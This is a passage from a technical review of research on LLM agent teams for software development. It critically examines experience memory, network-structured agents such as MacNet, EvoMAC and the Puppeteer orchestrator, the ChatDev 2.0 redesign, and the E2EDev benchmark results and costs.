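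Dang and colleagues also measured the hit rate, the number of shortcuts that agents retrieved divided by the number in the pool. It rose under the successive pattern until the fifth batch and then levelled off, while under the cumulative pattern it fell steadily. They took these trends as signs that the shortcuts were getting better under the successive pattern and worse under the cumulative one. But the cumulative rate would fall even if every shortcut were excellent. If 200 projects retrieve 1,000 different shortcuts, the rate is 50% for a pool of 2,000 and 12.5% for a pool of 8,000.

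Another measurement weakens the case that experience goes stale. Under the cumulative pattern, agents retrieved shortcuts from all earlier batches in roughly equal proportions. The oldest examples, which came from agents with no experience, matched new requests about as well as recent ones did.

IER took about 180 seconds per program, 21% longer than ChatDev and 46% longer than Co-Learning. Dang and colleagues consider the increase insubstantial, but it cancels the time that Co-Learning had saved. The increase is also surprising, because they found that later batches needed fewer rounds of review and testing. They may have timed IER separately from the other two systems, since the times for ChatDev and Co-Learning match those in the earlier Co-Learning paper to four decimal places.

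### Three papers with different scores for the same systems

The ChatDev, Co-Learning and IER papers come from largely the same group and use the same dataset and GPT-3.5, so ChatDev should score about the same in each.

| | ChatDev paper | Co-Learning paper | IER paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, completeness | 0.5600 | 0.6131 | 0.7337 |
| ChatDev, executability | 0.8800 | 0.8800 | 0.8040 |
| ChatDev, quality | 0.3953 | 0.4267 | 0.4665 |
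| Co-Learning, quality | – | 0.7304 | 0.5775 |
| IER, quality | – | – | 0.6372 and 0.6337 |

The Co-Learning column uses the higher of the two pairs of quality scores in that paper, 0.4267 for ChatDev and 0.7304 for Co-Learning. One version of *Experiential Co-Learning of Software-Developing Agents* gives an executability of 0.8800 for ChatDev and 0.9650 for Co-Learning, and with these figures the three parts of the quality score multiply to exactly the higher pair. These scores are therefore products of averages, not the result of scoring each program separately.

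IER's best score is 0.0597 above Co-Learning's in the same paper. Two differences between papers are larger than that gain:

- ChatDev's quality varies by 0.0712.
- Co-Learning's quality falls by 0.1529, more than two and a half times the gain. Its original score of 0.7304 is higher than anything IER achieved.

One possible reason is how the papers split the requests. Co-Learning originally learned from 800 projects, whereas IER works in batches of 200. If Dang and colleagues rebuilt Co-Learning's pool from a single batch, it had a quarter as many projects to learn from. The model may also have changed, because OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo under the same name. The two later papers' narrower definition of completeness might help explain ChatDev's rising completeness, but not Co-Learning's fall, since both papers use it.

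Chance also affects the results, because a language model can write a different program each time it receives the same request. Treating about 200 requests as independent draws gives the gain of 0.0597 a standard error of roughly 0.03. The gain is a little under two standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance. Co-Learning's fall is about five standard errors, so something in the set-up almost certainly changed.

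None of the three papers reports repeated runs, which would have distinguished between these explanations. A score of 0.637 would be a clear improvement if Co-Learning had scored between 0.56 and 0.60 in five runs on the same requests, but it would mean little if Co-Learning had ranged from 0.50 to 0.70. Each repetition of IER would have to cover all six batches, because a lucky or unlucky early batch affects the examples that later agents receive.

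### Experience memory on real repositories

Researchers have since tested the idea on existing code repositories, where an agent has to fix a reported fault and hidden tests check the result. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment three times. They gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 99 faults from Python projects and a pool of 300 records of earlier work. A model had condensed each record from tens of thousands of tokens to about 270, with headings for finding the fault, understanding it, fixing it and verifying the fix. The agent received the closest match at the start. If one of its tests failed, it also saw the edits from the old project, but only for one turn.

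In three runs on the 99 faults, the agent fixed 27, 29 and 26 with memory and 23, 26 and 25 without it. The averages are 27.6% and 24.9%, a relative gain of 11%, about the same as IER's gain over Co-Learning. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues paired the runs fault by fault. Only the agent with memory succeeded in 20 pairs, and only the agent without it succeeded in 12. If memory made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The cost saving was clearer, as the agent with memory used 17% fewer tokens when weighted by price.

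The *REM* experiment did not reproduce an earlier result. In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built these 99 tasks and found that a summary of the right earlier project raised the success rate from 26.3% to 34.3%. In the *REM* experiment, which used a different agent, the rate was 23.2% both with and without the summary.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemDev-Bench*, looked more closely at harm. They paired 344 Python tasks with earlier tasks from the same repository, and engineers checked how relevant each earlier task was. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved the earlier tasks in order while a memory system recorded notes. It then tried the target task three times with the notes frozen. The team blocked web access because an agent that could search the web often found the published fix. Without any memory, the agent solved 93.3% of tasks with web access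 and 73.2% with it blocked.

They tested five memory systems on two groups of tasks. On 133 hard tasks that the agent had usually failed, it solved 35.3% without memory and at most 42.6% with it. When the history held only relevant tasks, memory turned about 11.7% of attempts from failure to success, averaged over the five systems, and 7.1% from success to failure. Adding unrelated tasks to the history left the first figure almost unchanged and raised the second to 8.0%. On 50 easy tasks, the agent solved 94.0% without memory and 93.5% with unrelated tasks in the history, a difference too small to matter by itself.

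Random variation between runs also turns some failures into successes and some successes into failures, so the team read the failed attempts on tasks that the agent had always solved without memory. In 115 of these attempts, a stored note had visibly influenced the wrong decision. Most often, the agent applied an old fix to the wrong part of the program, even after finding the right file.

A note can mislead an agent in even simpler ways. Lindenbauer, Groh and Schütze (2025), in *From Knowledge to Noise*, added lessons from past projects to an existing coding agent and tested it on 45 tasks. The agent solved 42% without the lessons and 31% with them. In one failure, it ignored the faulty function and examined a different one named "clean". One of the stored lessons happened to contain the word "clean". When the researchers deleted that lesson, the agent solved the task.

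These studies stored notes and summaries, whereas IER gives the programmer a complete program to imitate. A whole program works as an example when programs are as short as ChatDev's, but it is much harder to use in a large repository, where the fix may be a few lines that make sense only in their original place. *VibeMemBench* (2026) provides evidence that the form of an example matters. Each of its 111 tasks has an earlier experience that helped a reference model. A short record of that experience raised the success rates of four out of five other models by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points, though none of these gains was statistically clear. When four existing memory systems chose and wrote the records themselves, 11 of 12 combinations of system and model did no better than having no memory. In 69% of the cases where memory lowered the score, the system had found relevant history but lost the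 fix or buried it in a long transcript.

The effect of memory also depends on the strength of the model. In the *REM* experiment, the two strongest of five models lost between 2.0 and 9.1 percentage points with memory, while the three weaker ones gained 1.0 to 4.1 points from the short document. These figures come from single runs, but *VibeMemBench* found a similar pattern on individual tasks. In 61 of the 64 cases where the same record helped one model and hurt another, the model it helped had done worse on the task without memory. Dang and colleagues tested IER only on GPT-3.5, which is weaker than any of these models.

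## Changing the team's structure: agent networks, learned orchestration and ChatDev 2.0

Adding stored experience did not change ChatDev's chain of conversations, which followed the same phases in the same order for every request. From 2024, ChatDev's researchers and several other groups tried changing how the agents were arranged.

### A new process for each request, or several teams at once

*Think-on-Process* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has the model choose the phases. For each request, the model proposes a sequence, such as design, coding, review and testing. ChatDev carries it out, and the system records whether the program compiles. After 1,000 runs, Lin and colleagues kept the sequences that succeeded at least 30% of the time, combined them into one flow chart and added a written description of the chart to the prompt. With GPT-3.5, the description raised the share of games that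 compiled from 30% to 67%, and of educational programs from 18% to 46%. The baseline was a model proposing phases without the description, and it invented some, like "UsernameSet". Lin and colleagues did not compare this with ChatDev's fixed chain, whose programs ran 88% of the time in Qian and colleagues' own GPT-3.5 test.

Du, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Software Development through Cross-Team Collaboration*, kept the chain but ran eight teams on the same request. At two points the teams pause, the system discards the weakest programs, and an agent merges the rest in small groups until one is left. On 15 SRDD requests with GPT-3.5, this averaged 0.840 across completeness, executability and consistency, against 0.779 for ChatDev. Multiplying the three measures, as the original ChatDev test did, gives 0.587 and 0.472. Nearly all of the gain depends on discarding weak programs,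 since eight teams without that step scored only 0.775 on the average. The system apparently picks the weakest programs with the same measures as the final test, so a useful control would be to run ChatDev eight times and keep the highest-scoring program.

### MacNet: a network of actors and critics

ChatDev's researchers replaced the chain with a network called MacNet, which Qian, Xie and colleagues describe in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024). The network is a directed acyclic graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way links (edges), with no route that leads back to its start. Each node has an actor, an agent that writes or revises the program. Each edge has a critic, which tells the next actor what to improve.

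Suppose four actors, A to D, build a countdown timer, with links from A to B, A to C, B to D and C to D. An agent starts only when everything it depends on has finished. A writes a first version. The critic between A and B asks for an alarm, and B adds one. The critic between A and C asks for a pause button, and C adds one. D then receives two different timers and has to merge them before it makes its own revisions.

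A network with |V| nodes and |E| edges has |V| + |E| agents, so this one has eight. On each edge, the critic has one conversation with the earlier actor and one with the later actor.

As in ChatDev, only the finished program moves on. Qian, Xie and colleagues calculated how much this saves the last agent in a mesh, a network in which every node links to every later one. Let *n* be the number of nodes, *m* the maximum number of rounds in a conversation, *i* the average length of an instruction and *s* the average length of a program. Without the fixed terms for the request and the role prompt, the agent's token use is

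(2m − 1)(i + s)[n(n − 1)/2 + 2(n − 2)]

if all discussion moves on, and

m(i + s)[(n − 1) + 2(n − 2)]

if only programs do. The first grows with the square of *n* and the second in proportion to *n*. With 64 nodes and the three rounds used in the experiments, the expressions come to 10,700 and 561 times (i + s), a 19-fold saving.

The saving is per agent. A mesh of *n* agents has n(n − 1)/2 links regardless of how much each agent remembers, so the total number of conversations still grows with the square of *n*. Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) say in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* that a 50-node mesh can take up to ten hours to write a few hundred lines of code.

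### Which shape works best

Qian, Xie and colleagues compared six network shapes, with about four nodes each, using GPT-3.5. The random shape is a mesh with some links removed. The baseline is a single model prompted to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting).

| Arrangement | HumanEval (short functions) | SRDD (small programs) | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
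| One model, chain of thought | 0.6098 | 0.7222 | 0.5757 |
| Chain | 0.3720 | 0.8056 | 0.6078 |
| Star | 0.5549 | 0.7679 | 0.6267 |
| Tree | 0.4878 | 0.8044 | 0.6015 |
| Layers | 0.4939 | 0.7623 | 0.5629 |
| Mesh | 0.5122 | 0.7792 | 0.6316 |
| Random | 0.5244 | 0.8054 | 0.6522 |

Every shape beat the single model on SRDD, where the plain chain narrowly came first, but all of them did worse than the single model on HumanEval, where the chain came last. This may be because repeated revision fills placeholders and removes crashes, which the SRDD score rewards, but can also break a short function that was already right. The SRDD scores here are probably averages too, because a product of 0.80 would require almost every program to be complete and to run.

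The random network had the best overall average, but its lead over the single model comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On the other three tests, the single model averaged 0.650 and the random network 0.640.

The random network may have done better than the mesh because a very dense network gives each agent more comments than it can use, as Qian, Xie and colleagues suggest. They also suggest that random links help by acting as shortcuts between distant agents, but that cannot explain the advantage over the mesh, where every pair already has a direct link. The random network also took about 52% less time than the mesh.

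Networks that branch out also did much better than the same networks with their links reversed, where many programs arrive at one node. Merging several programs seems to be the hard step, which would also explain why Du and colleagues' eight teams did no better than one until the system discarded the weakest programs.

### Growing to a thousand agents

The team then doubled the number of nodes repeatedly, from 1 to 64. A mesh with 64 nodes has 2,016 links, so the "over a thousand agents" in the paper's abstract are mostly critics. Average quality rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. Qian, Xie and colleagues describe this with a logistic curve,

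f(|V|) = γ / (1 + e^(−β(log |V| − α))) + δ,

and call the pattern a collaborative scaling law. The four Greek letters are constants fitted separately for each shape. Four adjustable constants can fit seven network sizes quite closely, so a good fit is weak evidence for a law.

The paper describes 16 nodes as a reasonable choice, and most network shapes stopped improving at around a hundred agents. The largest networks therefore show that the method can run at that size, but they give little reason to use so many agents.

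They attribute the improvement to larger networks being more likely to raise rare but useful points. If each critic has a probability *p* of mentioning a particular fault, at least one of *k* critics mentions it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a fault that one comment in fifty would mention, that probability is 11% with the 6 critics of a four-node mesh and 91% with the 120 critics of a sixteen-node mesh. Actors carried out 93.10% of the critics' suggestions, which helps when a suggestion is right, but they may follow bad advice just as readily.

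The output also became 7.51 times longer between 1 and 16 nodes, and Qian, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures give longer output higher scores. They checked whether the baselines would improve with the same number of model calls. Majority voting among independent answers added only 0.9% and stopped helping at about eight agents.

### EvoMAC: rewriting the team after each test

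A person chooses MacNet's shape in advance, and nothing in the network changes if the program fails. Hu and colleagues built EvoMAC to reorganise its team during a project, using the results of tests that it writes itself. It works in five steps:

1. An organiser agent splits the request into subtasks, assigns a coder to each, and records which subtasks depend on others.
2. A separate testing team writes unit tests from the same request.
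3. The coders write the program, and the system runs the tests and saves the log.
4. A "gradient agent" reads the log, first checks whether a test is itself wrong, and then names the files and functions at fault.
5. An updating agent removes coders whose subtasks are finished, adds the suggested repair to the prompt of any coder that made a mistake, and creates coders for requirements that the team missed. It also reorders the work.

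The new team then writes the next version. If X is the request, Aₖ the coding team in round *k* and T the tests, the loop is

Gₖ = Φ(X, Aₖ)

Lₖ = ⟨Gₖ, T⟩

Aₖ₊₁ = U(Aₖ, ∇Lₖ)

where Gₖ is the program, Φ the team's work, Lₖ the test log, ∇Lₖ the gradient agent's written analysis and U the update. Hu and colleagues call this textual backpropagation, after the method that trains a neural network by passing numerical errors backwards through it. Here the errors are sentences, the model's parameters stay fixed, and the changes last for only one request.

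One of the games in their benchmark, rSDE-Bench, is Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The requirements fix the starting coordinates and the format of a log file that records every move. If a coder writes each log entry before the move, the recorded position is out of date and a unit test fails. The gradient agent then identifies the logging function, and the updating agent updates that coder's prompt with an instruction to log the position after the move.

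The benchmark has 45 websites with 539 tests and 8 games with 77 tests. Basic tests check things such as whether a button exists or a character moves, and advanced tests cover game rules or the handling of user accounts. Every system in the comparison below ran on GPT-4o mini, and the figures are percentages of tests passed.

| | Websites, basic | Websites, advanced | Games, basic | Games, advanced |
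|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 62.90 | 44.40 | 42.76 | 30.10 |
| ChatDev | 62.67 | 43.45 | 53.63 | 32.26 |
| MetaGPT | 15.41 | 0.00 | 16.67 | 0.00 |
| EvoMAC | 89.38 | 65.05 | 77.54 | 51.60 |

EvoMAC leads by a large margin in every comparison, and its ablation study lets readers separate the value of running tests from the value of adding agents.

| Version | Websites, basic | Websites, advanced | Games, basic | Games, advanced |
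|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coder, no tests | 63.70 | 41.70 | 42.76 | 30.10 |
| Several coders, no tests | 67.47 | 39.27 | 68.10 | 41.93 |
| One coder, one tester, with test runs | 80.82 | 60.32 | 71.73 | 41.93 |
| Both teams, with an agent's critique instead of test runs | 78.08 | 52.23 | 55.80 | 33.32 |
| Both teams, with test runs | 90.75 | 67.20 | 77.54 | 51.60 |

The version with one coder and one tester achieves 55% to 83% of the full system's gain over a lone coder. A single agent that wrote and ran its own tests might do about as well, but the study has no such baseline. Adding agents beyond the coder and tester raises scores on basic website tests by about 10 points.

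When an agent critiqued the code without running it, the games scored 55.80% on basic tests, down from 68.10% for the first draft by several coders. The same critique improved the websites, but much less than real test results did.

EvoMAC's prompts also suit the benchmark's games unusually well. The games require a log file called game.log, which the organiser's prompt makes a default subtask, and the testing team's prompt begins with checks on logging. ChatDev and MetaGPT had to find the requirement in the task description. With only eight games, this could explain a good part of EvoMAC's lead on games, though not its lead on websites.

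Repeated rounds fixed faults in page display quickly, while errors in game logic persisted and progress levelled off.

### A learned orchestrator

EvoMAC does not keep its improvements after each request. In 2025, Dang and colleagues introduced Puppeteer, a system with a trained central orchestrator that carries over what it learns about choosing agents from one task to the next.

The agents in Puppeteer have no job titles. Each combines a backbone model, a way of reasoning (such as dividing up the task, criticising or revising) and sometimes a tool, such as web search or a code interpreter. The orchestrator is a separate model that chooses among them. At step *t* it reads the request τ and the state Sₜ, which holds everything the agents have produced so far, and draws the next agent from a probability distribution:

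aₜ ~ π(Sₜ, τ)

The chosen agent works, its output becomes part of the state, and the orchestrator chooses again. This repeats until the orchestrator picks a terminator agent or the budget runs out. For a small program, it might choose a planner, then an agent with a code interpreter, then the terminator.

Dang and colleagues train the orchestrator with REINFORCE, a standard method of reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards. After a batch of N runs, the method estimates how to change the orchestrator's parameters θ:

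∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ (Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | Sₜ)) · R

Choices from runs with a high total reward R become more likely. The agents themselves stay the same.

The reward combines quality with cost. If the run ends at step T, then

R_T = r − λC_T

Rₜ = γRₜ₊₁ − λCₜ, for t < T

Cₜ = F log(1 + t/φ)

Here *r* is the quality of the result, from 0 to 1. For questions with a known answer, *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Cₜ is the cost of step *t*, F scales with the computation the step uses, and φ is the maximum number of steps. In the experiments, λ, the weight on cost, is 0.1, and γ, which slightly discounts later rewards, is 0.99.

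This favours short runs. If F is 1, φ is 4 and steps are numbered from 1, a two-step run that produces a program of quality 0.80 gets a reward of 0.730, while a four-step run with the same quality gets 0.592. The four-step run would need a quality of about 0.94 to match the two-step run's reward.

Dang and colleagues tested a pool of small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and a pool of large models such as GPT-4 Turbo. They used SRDD and three tests covering mathematics, general knowledge and writing. For the small pool, they report scores before and after training.

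| | SRDD | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 0.4615 | 0.4214 |
| AFlow, an automatically designed workflow for one agent | 0.6362 | 0.5364 |
| MacNet | 0.2017 | 0.2862 |
| Puppeteer, all agents on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6983 → 0.7249 | 0.5068 → 0.6147 |
| Puppeteer, agents on different models | 0.6653 → 0.6266 | 0.6273 → 0.6324 |

Training the orchestrator helped overall, but on software it brought a small gain in one configuration and a loss in the other. The untrained orchestrator already beat AFlow on SRDD, so most of Puppeteer's lead there comes from the available agents and tools, or from the orchestrator's starting point. The orchestrator started as a version of a 70-billion-parameter model, five times the size of the largest agent in the small pool, and the baselines had no such model.

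With the large models, training raised the team's average from 0.6893 to 0.7731. AFlow, the best single-agent method, scored 0.6899, about the same as the untrained team, so the team's lead over AFlow came entirely from training.

MacNet scored poorly on SRDD in these tests, with 0.2017 using Llama 3.1 8B and 0.4228 using the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 0.6061 alone. In its own paper, MacNet had beaten a single model on the same dataset. The two papers share several authors, so unfamiliarity with the system is unlikely to explain the reversal. The reversal probably reflects changes in the backbone model and the scoring, and it makes the earlier result less convincing.

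Token use fell during training in almost all settings. With large models, the orchestrator learned to stop earlier and call fewer agents. With small models, it called about as many agents but chose ones that used fewer tokens. These comparisons are only with the untrained orchestrator, so they do not show that Puppeteer uses fewer tokens than one model given one prompt.

The trained orchestrator also tended to call the same few agents repeatedly, which created loops. MacNet and EvoMAC do not allow loops, and *AnyMAC* (2025) criticises acyclic designs because they cannot consult an agent twice. In one example from Dang and colleagues, training reduced several separate chains, with pairs of agents in conversation, to one agent that reasoned continuously.

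*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, points out that the fixed pool of agents limits the gains. Another survey, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), warns that a central controller may scale poorly with the number of agents and can become a single point of failure.

### ChatDev 2.0

While this research went on, the ChatDev software changed in smaller steps. OpenBMB gives these dates:

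| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2023 | First version of the code repository |
| 30 July 2023 | Users can edit the chain, phases and roles |
| 28 August 2023 | Public release |
| 20 September 2023 | A person can take the reviewer's place |
| 2 November 2023 | Agents can extend existing code |
| 15 November 2023 | Web service |
| 25 January 2024 | Experiential Co-Learning added |
| 12 June 2024 | MacNet announced, with its code in a separate branch |
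| 26 May 2025 | Puppeteer announced, with its code in a separate branch |
| 7 January 2026 | ChatDev 2.0 |

ChatDev 2.0, also called DevAll, replaced the simulated company on the main branch, the primary version of the project's code, with a general tool for building agent workflows. Without programming, users drag and drop agents on a visual canvas, set what information passes between them, and start the workflow from a web page. The ready-made examples include workflows for making data charts, 3D models, research reports and teaching videos, as well as games.

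OpenBMB moved the original ChatDev software to a branch called chatdev1.0, which it says it will maintain, and rebuilt the ChatDev process as one of the new workflows, in a file named ChatDev_v1.yaml. People can still give feedback while the agents work. ChatDev 2.0 is no longer built on the assumption that the user wants software and that a fixed company of CEO, programmer and tester should produce it.

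OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0 Release* gives scope and ease of use as the reasons for the new version. OpenBMB calls 2.0 a "conceptual generalization" of 1.0, intended to extend ChatDev beyond software engineering, and encourages users who want flexible orchestration to move to it. OpenBMB does not claim in the release note that 2.0 writes better programs than 1.0.

OpenBMB later added a Python package in version 2.2.0, which lets programmers run the same workflows from their own code. OpenClaw, a separate agent tool, can also create new ChatDev teams from a written request. Otherwise the user decides which agents to include and how to connect them, much as ChatDev's developers did for the original chat chain.

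## E2EDev: agent teams against a single prompt on tested requirements

In E2EDev, Liu and colleagues gave 46 small web projects to a single prompt, GPT-Engineer and four agent teams, running each on six backbone models. None of these systems was their own, and the projects' requirements are precise enough for a script to test. ChatDev met fewer requirements than the single prompt on four of the six models and cost at least ten times as much on all six.

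### Where the requirements come from

Liu and colleagues collected 158 popular web projects from GitHub and kept the 46 that ran in the Chrome browser without serious errors, worked as expected, and were simple enough for a person to evaluate in about five minutes. The most common kinds are calculators, form and account managers, and small games. About a quarter of the projects store data in the browser, and another quarter use outside resources such as audio files or online data services.

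GPT-4o agents then drafted requirements and tests from each project's source code. People had to correct about 20% of the requirements and nearly half of the test cases, which took an average of 3.5 hours per project. Liu and colleagues also ran every test on the original project and kept only those it passed, so at least one program is known to pass each test. The final set has 244 requirements and 703 tests, or about five requirements and 15 tests per project. Requirements average 64 words.

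### A piano key and its test

One project is a piano that people play by clicking on its keys. Its first requirement is that a click on any key plays the matching sound file and highlights the key by giving it the label "active", which the page must remove after 150 milliseconds. One of the tests for this requirement reads, in shortened form:

- **Given** that the page has loaded and the piano keys are visible,
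- **When** the user clicks the white key "piano-key-a",
- **Then** the sound plays, the key gains the label "active", and the label disappears after 150 milliseconds.

The Given-When-Then format comes from behaviour-driven development, a practice in which programmers describe what a user does and should see, without referring to the code. A Python script carries out each step in a real browser. It finds the piano key by its identifier, "piano-key-a", which the requirement specifies in advance.

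The printed example has two faults. The step that should check the sound contains only "pass", so a silent piano would pass this test. The request also spells the identifier attribute two ways, "data-test-id" in the overview and "data-testid" in the requirement, and the script recognises only the second. A programmer agent that followed the overview would fail every test that clicks a key, even if its piano worked. One example can't show how common such faults are. Ten experts later reviewed a sample of 100 test cases and largely agreed, but they may not have compared the scripts with the requests line by line.

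### Requirement accuracy and test accuracy

Liu and colleagues score each program in two ways:

requirement accuracy = requirements for which every test passes / all requirements

test accuracy = tests passed / all tests

Suppose a project has five requirements with three tests each, and its program fails three of the 15 tests. Test accuracy is 80% whichever tests fail. If all three failures belong to one requirement, requirement accuracy is also 80%, but if they belong to three different requirements, it is 40%. Requirement accuracy is the stricter measure, and it is closer to what a customer cares about, because a piano key that plays but stays highlighted does not do what the customer asked. Liu and colleagues also report a weighted average, with a weight of 60% for requirement accuracy and 40% for test accuracy.

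They ran every system three times on each project and averaged the results.

### Results on six models

The models are Claude Haiku 4.5, two OpenAI models, and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The teams include ChatDev, MetaGPT, and Self-Collaboration, which is Dong and colleagues' team of analyst, coder and tester. They also include MapCoder, built for programming contests, whose four agents recall similar problems, plan, write the code and debug it. The table gives requirement accuracy in percent.

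| Backbone model | Single prompt | GPT-Engineer | Self-Collaboration | MapCoder | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.7 | 53.8 | 49.0 | 49.6 | 44.7 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 50.8 | 46.8 | 47.7 | 42.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.8 | 42.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 | 33.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Max | 43.3 | 49.6 | 42.3 | 48.8 | 43.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen-70B | 35.8 | 42.1 | 42.6 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
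| Qwen-7B | 22.4 | 24.0 | 20.7 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 0.0 |

With Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatDev met 4.0 percentage points fewer requirements than the single prompt, or about ten fewer of the 244. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap, because the standard deviation between runs was 1.3 points for the single prompt and 1.5 for ChatDev. The 3.2-point gap with GPT-4o is less certain because ChatDev's runs varied more. ChatDev trailed by more than 11 points with the two smallest models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen-7B. It tied with the single prompt with Qwen-Max and clearly outperformed it with Qwen-70B, by 7.4 points.

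Liu and colleagues attribute ChatDev's win on Qwen-70B to that model's ability to follow instructions, which ChatDev's prompts depend on. But the single prompt did unusually badly with this model, and every other system except MetaGPT beat the single prompt by at least 4.8 points. GPT-Engineer, which has no team, gained 6.3 points, so most of ChatDev's 7.4-point gain doesn't require conversation between agents.

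GPT-Engineer beat the single prompt on five of the six models and beat every team on five of the six. It makes one pass, like the single prompt, and costs almost the same. It differs in its prepared instructions, which Liu and colleagues say lead the model to analyse the requirements step by step before it writes code.

This reverses the result of Qian and colleagues' test, where ChatDev led mainly because more of its programs ran. On E2EDev there are fewer crashes for a team to prevent, because a simple web page needs no installation and a browser displays as much of a faulty page as it can. The models are also stronger than GPT-3.5, which the earlier test used, and leave fewer gaps in their code.

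None of the systems is reliable. GPT-Engineer with Claude Haiku 4.5 meets 54% of requirements. If each requirement succeeded independently at that rate, a project with five requirements would be entirely correct less than 5% of the time. Failures tend to cluster in the same projects, so the true share is probably higher. Many failures are partial. On a measure that gives credit for incomplete work, the single prompt's score with GPT-4o rises from 46% to 73%, and ChatDev's from 43% to 69%.

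The same systems score similarly on short functions. On HumanEval's 164 problems with GPT-4o, the single prompt solved 89.0% and ChatDev solved 90.9%, a difference of three problems. ChatDev cost 17 times as much.

### Cost, time and dialogue turns

The cost and time per project with Claude Haiku 4.5 were:

| System | Cost | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | $0.015 | 53 |
| GPT-Engineer | $0.016 | 59 |
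| Self-Collaboration | $0.014 | 75 |
| MapCoder | $0.099 | 129 |
| ChatDev | $0.174 | 335 |
| MetaGPT | $0.090 | 366 |

ChatDev cost almost 12 times as much as the single prompt and took more than six times as long. Self-Collaboration, a team of three agents that made at most three calls to the model, cost slightly less than the single prompt and met about as many requirements.

Most of ChatDev's cost comes from input tokens. With GPT-4o, it used about 53,900 input tokens per project, compared with MapCoder's 16,800, but generated only about 6,000 output tokens, compared with MapCoder's 6,700. The reported costs are consistent with prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, at which input accounts for 69% of ChatDev's $0.195 per project.

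The agents also talked longer than necessary. ChatDev averaged 15.7 dialogue turns per project with GPT-4o, 12.5 with Qwen-Max and 11.6 with Qwen-70B, while the shortest GPT-4o project took nine. Liu and colleagues traced much of the excess to the marker that ends a conversation. When the agents choose a programming language, they are supposed to write the marker followed by the language's name, but models often wrote "Finish" after it instead. The conversation then continued, and with Qwen-7B it often reached the limit of 20 turns. In code review, every model reached the maximum number of turns because even a small deviation, such as an extra space, stopped the software from recognising the marker.

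This waste is a software fault, and a more tolerant check would remove some of it without changing the team. It wouldn't close the twelvefold gap in cost, though, because even a project of nine turns makes several times as many calls as a single prompt.

### What went wrong in the programs

To find out why programs failed, Liu and colleagues had software-testing experts examine 360 of them by hand, covering ten projects for every combination of system and model. The experts used the programs, read the code and put each failed requirement into one of four categories:

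- Code inconsistency: a button exists, for example, but the function behind it is missing or empty.
- Missing requirement: the program has no trace of the feature.
- Misaligned requirement: the feature exists but works differently from the description. A to-do list that should delete an item on a right-click has a delete button instead.
- Detail mismatch: the feature mostly works but fails in unusual cases or gives the wrong feedback.

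Every system had trouble with details. Liu and colleagues argue that teams make this worse, because each agent tends to keep a requirement's main function and drop its finer conditions when passing it on. In their example, a calculator must append an operator to the display when the user clicks it, but keep only the last one if the user clicks several in a row, so pressing 5, +, × and 3 should show "5×3".

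With ChatDev, the plan that reached the programmer described a function that "Appends clicked operator to the display" but omitted the rule about consecutive operators, and the program failed that test. MapCoder's first agent recalled a to-do list, a weather app and a quiz as similar problems, none of which has a similar rule. MapCoder's plan also omitted the rule, and its program failed too. Self-Collaboration's analyst included the rule in both its list of subproblems and its plan, and the coder implemented it correctly with GPT-4o. In this case an agent's intermediate document preserved the detail, so a handoff does not have to lose information.

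MapCoder's recalled examples also show the limits of learning from past work. Co-Learning's agents benefited from stored programs of the same kind as the one they were writing, but MapCoder's examples had little in common with its task beyond both being web applications. With Qwen-7B, 44 of MapCoder's 46 failures were code inconsistencies.

ChatDev and the single prompt left out the most requirements with GPT-4o, Qwen-Max and Qwen-70B. Liu and colleagues attribute ChatDev's omissions to its programmer receiving high-level guidance from the CEO without the detailed specifications. This is only partly right, because the coding prompt also includes the customer's request, which in E2EDev contains every requirement. They themselves credit ChatDev with repeating the original requirements in its prompts, which helps preserve details. The programmer does lack an analysis like the one Self-Collaboration's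 analyst writes, which turns each requirement into a list of things to build.

The counts for the two smallest models also complicate this explanation:

| Model and system | Code inconsistency | Missing | Misaligned | Detail mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, single prompt | 0 | 3 | 9 | 22 |
| GPT-4o mini, MapCoder | 1 | 0 | 3 | 26 |
| GPT-4o mini, ChatDev | 3 | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| Qwen-7B, single prompt | 12 | 5 | 20 | 11 |
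| Qwen-7B, MapCoder | 44 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen-7B, ChatDev | 12 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

Here ChatDev left out no requirements, while the single prompt left out three and five. The last row also looks incomplete. It lists 27 failures for ChatDev, against 48 for the single prompt, although ChatDev met only half as many requirements in the automatic tests with this model.

Teams did better at avoiding misaligned requirements, which Liu and colleagues regard as the main benefit of splitting the work. An agent that first identifies the parts of the page and the functions behind them gives the programmer a structure close to what the user described. With GPT-4o mini, the single prompt had nine failures of this kind and MapCoder three, but ChatDev had eight and Self-Collaboration 12. MapCoder's zero with Qwen-7B means little because almost all the programs it wrote with that model were broken in more basic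 ways.

### Why MetaGPT met almost no requirements

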